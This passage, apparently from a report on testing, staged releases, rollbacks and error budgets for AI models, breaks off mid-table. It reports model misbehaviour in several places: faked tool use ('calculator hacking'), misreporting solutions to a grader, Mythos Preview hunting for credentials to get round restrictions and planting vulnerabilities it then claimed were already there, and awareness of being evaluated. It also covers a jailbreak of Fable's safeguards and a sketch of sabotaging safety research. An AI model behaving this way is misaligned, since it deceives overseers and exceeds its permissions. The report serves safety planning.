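Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. They assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones and did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal. The forecasts therefore account only for the scale of use, so a developer has to allow separately for attackers and new uses. They are most useful for showing when to keep working even though no test has failed, which is when a forecast exceeds the limit in an exit criterion.

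### Simulating a release with real conversations

OpenAI introduced the other method in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, to supplement targeted tests and red-teaming. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how it works. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

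The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about tool use. They made the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use.

The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. Most of the simulation's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

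However, the simulation failed its main test, because its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, although they were closer in 11 of 20 categories. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many respects, so that assumption was hard to beat. But the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Warnings about large changes are more useful to a developer than slightly better estimates of rates that stayed the same.

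The researchers' worst prediction was for a behaviour they call "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, so the prediction would have been falsely reassuring. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

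The simulation was much more successful at avoiding evaluation awareness, because starting from real conversations removed most of the cues that reveal a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. It had explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 26.8% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones.

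Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to notice it. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a behaviour once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was roughly one in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would be expected to occur 20 times in the sample. The rule of three requires only three expected occurrences, because it applies when testers recognise a failure the first time they see it. They are less likely to do so when the kind of failure is unfamiliar, so a developer should plan for several times as many samples as the rule gives.

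Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. And because the simulation covers only the model's next reply, it can't show how people will react to that reply.

Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and use networks. An unreleased model can't safely repeat these actions on live systems, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitator had little supporting information, a model asked to identify the real session chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code and a record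 of past tool responses, among other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Such simulations could let a developer examine realistic agent behaviour before giving the model to staff.

Outside testers usually have no access to a company's conversations, but they could use public chats instead, with less accurate results. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent OpenAI data.

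### Which work more computers can shorten

Automated tests are the easiest part of the period to speed up. Suppose a developer needs 1.5 million samples and each takes a minute. A thousand copies of the model would finish in 25 hours, and 10,000 copies would finish in 2.5 hours. More computers increase the rate of discovery in the stopping formula, at least for faults that automated tests can find. Doubling that rate in the earlier example cuts the best testing time from 30 days to 18.

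People still have to read the results. If an automated grader wrongly flags one sample in 1,000, it will produce 1,500 false alarms. Ten reviewers who each read 50 transcripts a day would need three days to check them. Skimming the transcripts can mislead reviewers. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made it look as if the grader was wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

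In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum gave typical durations for capability tests. Comparing a new model with earlier ones on mostly automated benchmarks takes days. It takes longer to find out whether a model can overcome a particular obstacle to causing severe harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. For models near a threshold of concern, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if early findings need investigation. These estimates cover only part of the pre-release period.

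Expert red-teaming is slower because each attack builds on the result of the last one. A specialist who sees a model almost comply will try a variation, then another. Hiring more specialists brings in more ideas but doesn't shorten the time one person needs to follow a promising line of attack.

In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to a model, give others only ordinary resources, and compare how well they do on tasks related to a real threat. Recruiting participants and giving them time to learn and do the tasks takes a while, no matter how many computers the developer owns. The Frontier Model Forum gives no typical length for these trials, but it calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests that running them periodically may be better than running them for every release.

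A test takes at least as long as the task it contains. If an agent takes five days to finish a project, running 1,000 copies at once produces 1,000 results but still takes five days. As models take on longer projects, realistic tests will take longer too, unless the models also work faster.

Developers also have to correct faults before they can test the corrected model. More computers speed up retraining and automated checks, but are less help to people working out why the model misbehaved.

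Some of the slow work can happen before the pre-release period starts. For example, staff from Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Because they are assessing the tests rather than a particular model, the six weeks need not delay a release. A developer can also recruit experts, build tests and practise running them on an older model before a new one is ready.

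### An example schedule

The schedule below is for a hypothetical model and starts from the first version complete enough to test. Different kinds of work run at the same time where possible.

| Work | Length in days | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, including reading the results | 4 | Day 0 | Day 4 |
| Human uplift trial | 21 | Day 0 | Day 21 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 | Day 4 | Day 14 |
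| Long tasks with a restricted group of staff | 14 | Day 4 | Day 18 |
| Correcting the faults found | 7 | Day 18 | Day 25 |
| Testing the corrected version | 7 | Day 25 | Day 32 |
| Reviewing the evidence and deciding | 3 | Day 32 | Day 35 |

These tasks would take 66 days if done one after another, but they overlap and take 35. The total is the length of the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for each other: the automated tests (4 days), the long tasks (14), the corrections (7), the second round of testing (7) and the decision (3). The uplift trial is the longest task, but it doesn't delay the decision because it finishes on day 21. The trial uses the uncorrected version, though, so the developer has to be confident that the corrections won't make the model more capable of helping with a weapon.

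If the developer had ten times as many computers, the first automated tests might take two days instead of four, with most of that time spent reading. The second round would still take seven days because it includes a five-day task and two days to examine the results. The total would fall from 35 days to 33. Doubling the number of red-teamers wouldn't change the date, though it would probably improve the testing.

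Now suppose the corrected version fails one of its tests on day 32 in the original schedule. The developer needs another seven days for corrections, seven for testing and three for the review, which brings the total to 49 days. If the developer had started each round with the quickest tests, the automated checks, and found the same failure on day 27, it could have finished on day 44, five days sooner, without dropping any tests.

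Planning for a failed test is sensible, because the second round tests whether the corrections worked. If each round has a one-in-three chance of failing and each failure adds 14 days to a 35-day schedule, the average total is 42 days. A developer that announces a launch for day 35 has a one-in-three chance of missing the date or being tempted to excuse a failure. Announcing day 49 leaves time for one failed round, so the developer can keep to the date in about eight cases out of nine.

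## Releasing in stages, and when a release can be taken back

The schedule in the previous section ends with one decision, after which everyone gets the model. A developer can instead give the model to a small group, watch what happens and then decide about everyone else. Some of the testing then happens during the release. This works well for faults that do little harm each time, show up quickly and stop when the developer withdraws the model, but it usually works badly for the faults people fear most.

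### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook for engineers who run online services, defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before going further. They send a small share of requests to the new version and leave the rest on the old one as the control. They release the new version to more users if it does about as well as the control, and roll it back if it does clearly worse.

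Engineers first choose what share of traffic the new version will handle. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it handled 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate would be 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The damage shrinks in proportion to the share, provided that engineers notice the fault and reverse the change as quickly as they would at full traffic.

Next they choose what to measure. Google recommends ranking the possible measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. For a simple web service, the best are error codes and response times. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users, and engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary.

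The comparison group has to run at the same time as the canary. If engineers compare Monday's new version with Sunday's old one, they may mistake a change in how people use the service for a fault. They also need separate figures for each group, because an overall failure rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise even when it combines a 20% rate in one group with almost none in the other.

Finally, they set the canary's duration, which should be long enough to receive a typical mix of requests, including at busy hours. When each piece of work takes a long time, as an AI agent's longer projects do, the canary must last at least as long as one piece. Google also suggests several stages. A small first stage can reveal crashes, and a larger one can then reveal subtler problems.

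Canaries prevent a useful share of failures in ordinary software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users would notice.

Choosing the measures is much harder for an AI model than for a web server, because a server failure usually produces an error code, while a lie can read like any other fluent answer. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 had in effect passed a canary, because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A developer therefore has to count complaints and ratings and also check a sample of the canary's replies for the behaviours in its exit criteria.

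The length of the canary depends on how rare those behaviours are. Suppose a canary produces 10,000 replies a day, and the old model makes a false claim about its work in one reply in 1,000. If the new model has the same rate, it will make about ten such claims in a day. One day is enough for a useful comparison, because a developer that rolls back at 16 or more would reject an equally good model less than 5% of the time and catch one with twice the rate about 84% of the time.

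For a behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 completions, the same canary would need 150 days to collect the 1.5 million samples that the rule of three requires. A week-long canary would have a 13% chance of including at least one case.

A larger service can collect the sample faster. If it answers a billion requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, it will have 1.5 million completions in under four hours. But that sample would contain three cases of the behaviour on average, all involving real users. Three rude replies would be acceptable, but helping one user make a biological weapon would not. Google notes that its own calculation covers only service availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

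A developer can avoid exposing users to the new version by sending it copies of live requests and discarding its answers, much as OpenAI does with old conversations in its simulations.

Releasing a model to a small share of traffic also gives little protection against deliberate misuse. If a developer gives a new model to a random 5% of accounts, an attacker who opens 100 accounts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting it on at least one. To limit misuse, the developer also has to control who gets the model.

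### Two outages caused by changes that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting computers from intruders. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update skipped these stages because it was configuration data, which told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sent such data out quickly to keep up with attackers.

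CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new kind of update that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in earlier updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. Part of the July update had something other than a wildcard in that field, and machines crashed when the program tried to read a value that wasn't there.

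CrowdStrike had sent out four updates of this kind without trouble and cited them as one reason for trusting the fifth. They were poor evidence because none had used the faulty part of the program. A canary release would almost certainly have revealed the fault, since a crashed machine is easy to notice. If the update had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed.

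A developer can withdraw a version far faster than its users can recover from it. CrowdStrike reversed its update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. People had to repair many of those by hand. On 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

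Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, had a different problem on 18 November 2025, while its engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a query to that database produced a file that Cloudflare's network used to tell automated visitors from people. On the parts of the database already changed, the query returned duplicate entries. The file doubled in size and exceeded a 200-entry limit in the software that routes traffic, which then failed, according to Cloudflare's (2025) report on the outage.

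The engineers had staged the database change, but the file it produced went to the whole network within minutes. The staging made the fault harder to diagnose. Some queries ran on changed parts of the database and others on unchanged parts, so the network received a mix of good and bad files and kept failing and recovering. Staff at first suspected an attack. They had most traffic flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and restored every service by 17:06.

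CrowdStrike now sends configuration updates first to a small canary group and then to larger and larger groups, with time to collect data at each step. Cloudflare later built a system called Snapstone, which by default rolls out configuration changes gradually, monitors them live and reverses them automatically if problems appear.

A developer can change many parts of an AI product without releasing a new model, including the system prompt, the classifiers, the tools that an agent can use and the information that the product stores about each user. Any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour for everyone within minutes, so a developer that stages only new models leaves important changes unstaged.

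Classifiers are the hardest part to release in stages, because a developer may need to change them quickly after someone finds a way around them. But a ten-minute trial of a new classifier on a small share of requests would delay an urgent fix very little, and would probably reveal a classifier that blocked nearly everything. Cloudflare's first automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic.

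### Limited releases of AI models

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading text in bulk, so it published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months. It published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse of the earlier versions. OpenAI could have stopped the release partway, but because it published the weights, it could not have taken back versions that people had already downloaded.

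Anthropic limited its April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason, to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme, could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. When it introduced Mythos 5.1, it still gave access only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

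A release like this differs from a canary in two ways. The delay is useful even if Anthropic learns nothing new about the model, because the partners repair software in the meantime. But Anthropic chose the partners for their skill and trustworthiness, so their experience is poor evidence of what the public would do with the model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Security workers OpenAI has vetted get a version that refuses less of their legitimate work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix worked. A smaller group gets a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for more sensitive tasks, including authorised attempts to break into systems, and faces stricter identity checks and account controls.

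OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. The preview therefore tests whether vetting and monitoring can replace some refusals. OpenAI expects to widen access as identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring improve, but it does not specify how much they must improve before the next stage.

Governments can also impose a stage. On 26 June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved partners, of which there were roughly 20 according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions (Quartz, 2026). Within twelve days of the preview's start, the Commerce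 Department had cleared a wide release, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026).

OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from users and developers. The extra days gave OpenAI and CAISI more time to find faults. But the partners' use was weak evidence about misuse, because twenty organisations whose names the government already has are unlikely to attempt a serious attack, even if the safeguards are poor.

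### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Fable used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. The same happened with suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model.

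In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had made these safeguards overly cautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but blocked some harmless requests and covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic planned to narrow them after release.

This was a reasonable way to save time. Users will complain if a needlessly strict classifier gives them weaker answers, and the developer can then adjust the classifier, but a classifier that is too loose may let through an attacker, who will not report the fault. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards and said the change would let Fable give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, although the model still passed requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to a weaker one.

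Another way of saving time, covertly limiting what a model can do, went badly. Anthropic disclosed in Fable's system card that when the model detected requests for help building frontier AI, the company would make its answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours and included safety experts who usually agree with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

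Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which allowed Anthropic "to ship quickly with very few false positives", but the company called this "the wrong tradeoff".

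Developers seldom admit so plainly that wanting to release sooner affected the design of a safeguard. Hiding the safeguard also made it harder to learn after release. Users who received a deliberately weakened answer could not report a false alarm, because the answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to those inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls for this purpose.

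The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the demonstration.

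Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others supported it. ABC News reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

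The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

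More testing before the release might have found this weakness, but probably not every weakness of its kind. Anthropic, outside organisations and government testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks no model can probably be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it relies on detecting successful attacks and responding to them.

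The nine weeks of limited access to Mythos Preview could not fill this gap, because the partners used a model with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. They learned what the model could do but had little chance to learn how well Fable's classifiers would hold up under public use. A developer that adds safeguards between two stages has to run new tests on them.

Anthropic withdrew the models quickly, but it could only withdraw them from all users at once. People who used Fable for accounting or translation lost access because of a dispute about cybersecurity. Before launch, a developer could build and test ways to withdraw a single ability, or to remove access for one group of users.

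The company and the government also had no agreed rule for which faults justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed that developers score a jailbreak on four points: how much help it gives beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was in the most severe class.

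Developers and governments could use these scores to decide when to roll back a release if they agreed on thresholds beforehand. For example, they could require a developer to withdraw a model's cybersecurity abilities within an hour if a jailbreak offered broad, easily repeated help that no other public tool provides. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic and Stamos describe it, would have fallen well below that threshold.

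### When learning after release can replace testing before it

A developer can safely leave a fault to be found after release if each occurrence does little harm, somebody notices it quickly, and a rollback ends the harm. All three conditions are necessary, and a simple calculation shows why noticing quickly matters so much.

If a service receives N requests a day, sends a share s of them to a new version that fails at a rate p, and takes D days to notice and reverse the fault, the expected number of failures is

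s × N × p × D.

Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day and the new version fails on one in 10,000. A canary release that sends 1% of requests to the new version would produce one failure a day, while a full release would produce 100. If the developer notices the fault and reverses the release after two days, the canary reduces the number of failures from 200 to 2.

Now suppose the fault takes 30 days to become visible, and the developer moves to a full release after seven days without a visible problem. There will be 7 failures in the first week and 2,300 in the next 23 days. An immediate full release would have produced 3,000, so the canary prevents only 23% of the failures. To prevent 99%, the developer would have to keep the canary at 1% for all 30 days.

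The table applies the three conditions to several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Harm each time | Time to notice | What remains after a rollback | When to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks harmless requests | Small | Hours | Almost nothing | After release |
| The model flatters users | Usually small | Days | Decisions that people made on bad advice | Before release, then in a small first stage |
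| An agent leaves a hidden weakness in code | Small to severe | Months, or never | The code, wherever people still use it | Before release, then in long, monitored use |
| The model gives crucial help with a biological weapon | Catastrophic | Perhaps only after an attack | The knowledge or the weapon | Before release |
| People misuse a model whose weights are public | Small to catastrophic | Varies | Every downloaded copy | Before publication |

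A developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights. It can delete its own copy, but other people will keep theirs, and they can run the model without classifiers or retrain it to stop refusing. Before the developer publishes the weights, testers therefore need to find out what the model can do without its safeguards. Offering the model on the developer's own servers for a few months first would reveal many ordinary faults, but it would reveal much less about what people could do after changing the weights.

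Catastrophic misuse fails all three conditions. A single success could cause enormous harm, investigators might never learn that the attacker had used the model, and withdrawing it would not undo the attack. A first stage with no known attacks is also weak evidence that the model is safe. If an attack takes a year to prepare, a developer would expect to see none in the first six months even if the model had helped someone plan one. The developer therefore has to test the model's capabilities and set up robust safeguards and access controls before the first stage begins.

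A release can appear to be going well while slow or hidden failures go unnoticed. Anthropic noticed the rare concealment by early versions of Mythos Preview only because it was monitoring its staff's use of the model. An ordinary customer would probably have missed it. If an agent had planted a weakness in a customer's code, withdrawing the model would not have removed it.

Keeping records can help developers find some of these failures later. Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks and attacks that extend over many requests. Investigators can search this data for earlier cases of a problem, but if the problem takes 60 days to appear, most of the relevant records will be gone. A developer that relies on finding slow failures after release needs to keep records for longer, which makes privacy harder to protect.

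### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In 2023, it argued that laboratory research could not predict every way people would use or abuse its systems, so learning from real use was essential to making them safer. It wanted to release new systems gradually to a widening group of people. It also thought society needed time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people would adjust better if they had experience with it.

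OpenAI gives similar reasons for its security programme. It hopes partners will protect their customers sooner and give feedback that shows "where tighter evaluation, verification, or safeguards are needed". One reason it gave for a phased release was uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol, including how the model might behave when people combined it with other tools.

There is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, including Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. According to Google, the same is true of ordinary software, because a test environment never exactly matches the real one. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem in real use.

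These arguments support giving a model to a small, monitored group before everyone else, but they don't justify shortening the tests that come before the first stage. A developer can learn a lot from the faults users report, but users who benefit from a fault have good reason to keep quiet about it. Some of the people a fault harms may never have used the model or agreed to take part in a trial.

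Critics can also question OpenAI's assumption that each release prepares the company and the public for a stronger model. This is plausible when the new model does the same things somewhat better, but less so when it gains an ability that earlier models lacked. Similarly, CrowdStrike's four successful updates did little to show whether a fifth would work, because the fifth was the first to use the 21st field.

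Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as more people depend on it. When the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The argument was reasonable in that case, but a company could also make it about a more serious fault. A release is easiest to stop while only a few hundred people have the model, so the company's managers should settle the hardest questions then.

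For each stage, the developer needs to write down in advance who will get the model, what to measure, how long the stage must last and which results would prevent the next stage. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber already has a limited group of users, monitoring and partners who report back. If OpenAI also published a limit on confirmed misuse, outsiders could judge whether the preview had succeeded before the company offered the model more widely.

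## Setting an allowed rate of failures and stopping when it is spent

An error budget is an allowed amount of failure, and new releases stop when it is used up. An AI developer could use one to decide how long to keep working on its next model, based on how its current model behaves. A simple example would be a published limit on confirmed misuse, which OpenAI could have set for its GPT-5.5-Cyber preview.

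### Indicators, objectives and burn rate

Google's *Implementing SLOs* explains how to set up a budget for failures. Engineers first choose an indicator, usually the number of good events divided by the number of all events, such as the share of a website's requests that get a successful reply. They then set a service level objective (SLO) for it, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The budget is the remaining 0.1%. A service that handles 3 million requests in that time can fail 3,000 of them, and a service measured by uptime can be down for 43.2 minutes.

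Google's engineers don't aim for 100% reliability. Changes to a service are the main cause of outages, so a team allowed no failures could never improve its service. Users would also hardly notice the difference. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one.

The burn rate is how fast a service is using up its budget, compared with the pace that would use all of it by the end of the period. With a 99.9% objective over 30 days, a steady failure rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and the budget lasts the full 30 days. If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A total outage uses it up in 43 minutes.

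Engineers can set alarms at different burn rates. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, the problem can wait until the next working day. Routine errors always use part of the budget. The example service in *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) loses half its budget to them, leaving the other half for new faults.

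### Google's example policy

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary mobile game whose team releases new server code every day. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority faults.

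The team must then work on reliability if its own code or procedures caused the failures. It may keep developing features if the failures came from a company-wide network problem, a service run by another team that has already frozen its own releases, or people the objective was never meant to cover, such as security testers.

A review is required when a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, and it must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

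These rules settle an old disagreement between product developers and reliability engineers about how much testing is enough. Companies tend to judge the developers by how quickly they release features and the engineers by how rarely the service fails. The amount of testing may then depend on who negotiates better, unless both groups agree on a failure budget in advance and a monitoring system measures how much of it has been used. Developers can take risks while plenty of the budget remains. When it is nearly gone, they ask for more testing themselves, because another failure would delay their own launch.

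Google adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch and the organisation has committed in writing to act on the budget. Otherwise, the organisation reports the objective without using it to make decisions.

At Google, product managers set the objective, and they have good reason to choose it carefully because customers leave a service that fails too often. Product managers would be the wrong people to decide how much serious misbehaviour by a model is acceptable, because much of the harm could fall on people who are not customers.

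### Behaviours that can and cannot have a budget

Even in ordinary software, some failures don't belong in a budget. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the fault quickly while the app keeps running. But if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it may be right to shut down the whole service until engineers fix the fault.

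A budget suits a behaviour if the developer could reasonably accept some number of cases in return for releasing sooner.

| Behaviour | Budget? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Yes | Count refusals in a sample of ordinary requests |
| Flattering users | Yes, for mild cases | Count cases in a sample of replies |
| Minor overreach, such as editing a file the user didn't mention | Yes | Count cases per 1,000 agent sessions |
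| Lying about work | Only as an alarm | Read every confirmed case and watch for a rise |
| Planting a weakness in software that people use | No | Stop the agents involved after one case |
| Giving crucial help with a biological weapon | No | Prevent it, and withdraw the ability after one case |

The developer has to sort cases by their consequences, because the same kind of behaviour can be trivial in one case and severe in another. Overpraising a poem is a small failure, but encouraging someone's delusions could contribute to a death.

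When a developer gives a behaviour no budget, it accepts no cases in return for speed and decides beforehand what to do after the first. It can't promise that the behaviour will never happen, because no amount of testing could support that promise. Counting cases afterwards is too late for harms like these, so the developer needs monitors that can halt an agent or call a person while the agent is working. Partnership on AI calls this real-time failure detection. Google's engineers face a similar problem with extremely reliable services. If a service is meant to be available 99.999% of the time, a total outage uses up a month's budget in 26 seconds, before most alarms could reach anyone, so the engineers have to design the service to make a total outage very unlikely.

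A failure budget makes sense when a severe harm would require many separate failures, but not when one act would be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system that sabotages safety research through the papers it writes. Since nobody can tell which errors would matter most, the sketch treats every error as the worst possible one. It argues that a system with a low enough error rate could not take enough bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome before further training corrected it.

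### Existing proposals

No frontier developer appears to have publicly tied the release of its models to an error budget. Existing proposals apply error budgets to AI agents that companies already use.

In *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing such agents, the budget covers hallucinated actions, policy breaches and overspending as well as ordinary failures. An agent gets more autonomy while plenty of its budget remains and more human review as the budget shrinks. Once the budget is gone, the agent's autonomy cannot expand.

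Microsoft (2026) included error budgets in Agent SRE, a component of a toolkit for controlling agents. The example objectives on the *Agent SRE* package page allow a factual error rate of up to 1% but require 100% compliance with policy, much the same division as in the table above. The sample code on the page sets the limit on factual errors at 5%, so users can evidently choose their own.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes separate failure budgets for four kinds of use: decisions with serious consequences, customer service, internal work and experiments. A critical failure counts as 3 against the budget, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

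Anthropic measures how often its models misbehave in internal use, but it has not published a count that triggers a particular response. Staff weigh several factors when deciding how much effort to give a problem found in monitoring, and Anthropic says they are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible way to use limited staff time, but it sets no fixed rate at which a minor fault would delay a release.

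### An example using the Mythos Preview rates

Anthropic's monitors reviewed its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview after the fact. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs). For example, when it lacked a password or key for a service, it sometimes searched for one elsewhere on the system.

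The monitors found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. When staff asked early versions to find vulnerabilities in software, they occasionally inserted one and reported it as though it had already been there. They did this only inside an isolated test environment, and Anthropic saw no clear case of dishonesty in the final model.

Another developer that monitors a million completions a day and adopts these two ceilings as its limits would allow 100 attempts to get round restrictions and 2 dishonest acts a day, or 3,000 and 60 over 30 days. These limits are generous, because Anthropic's figures are upper bounds and mostly describe versions that it went on to correct. Google warns that a team that bases its objective on current performance may commit itself to an unnecessarily strict one. But with misbehaviour, the greater danger is too lax a target, so the developer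 should lower its limits as its models improve.

The table applies Google's alarms and Thurgood's rules to the 3,000 attempts.

| Attempts to get round restrictions | Share of budget | Response |
|---|---|---|
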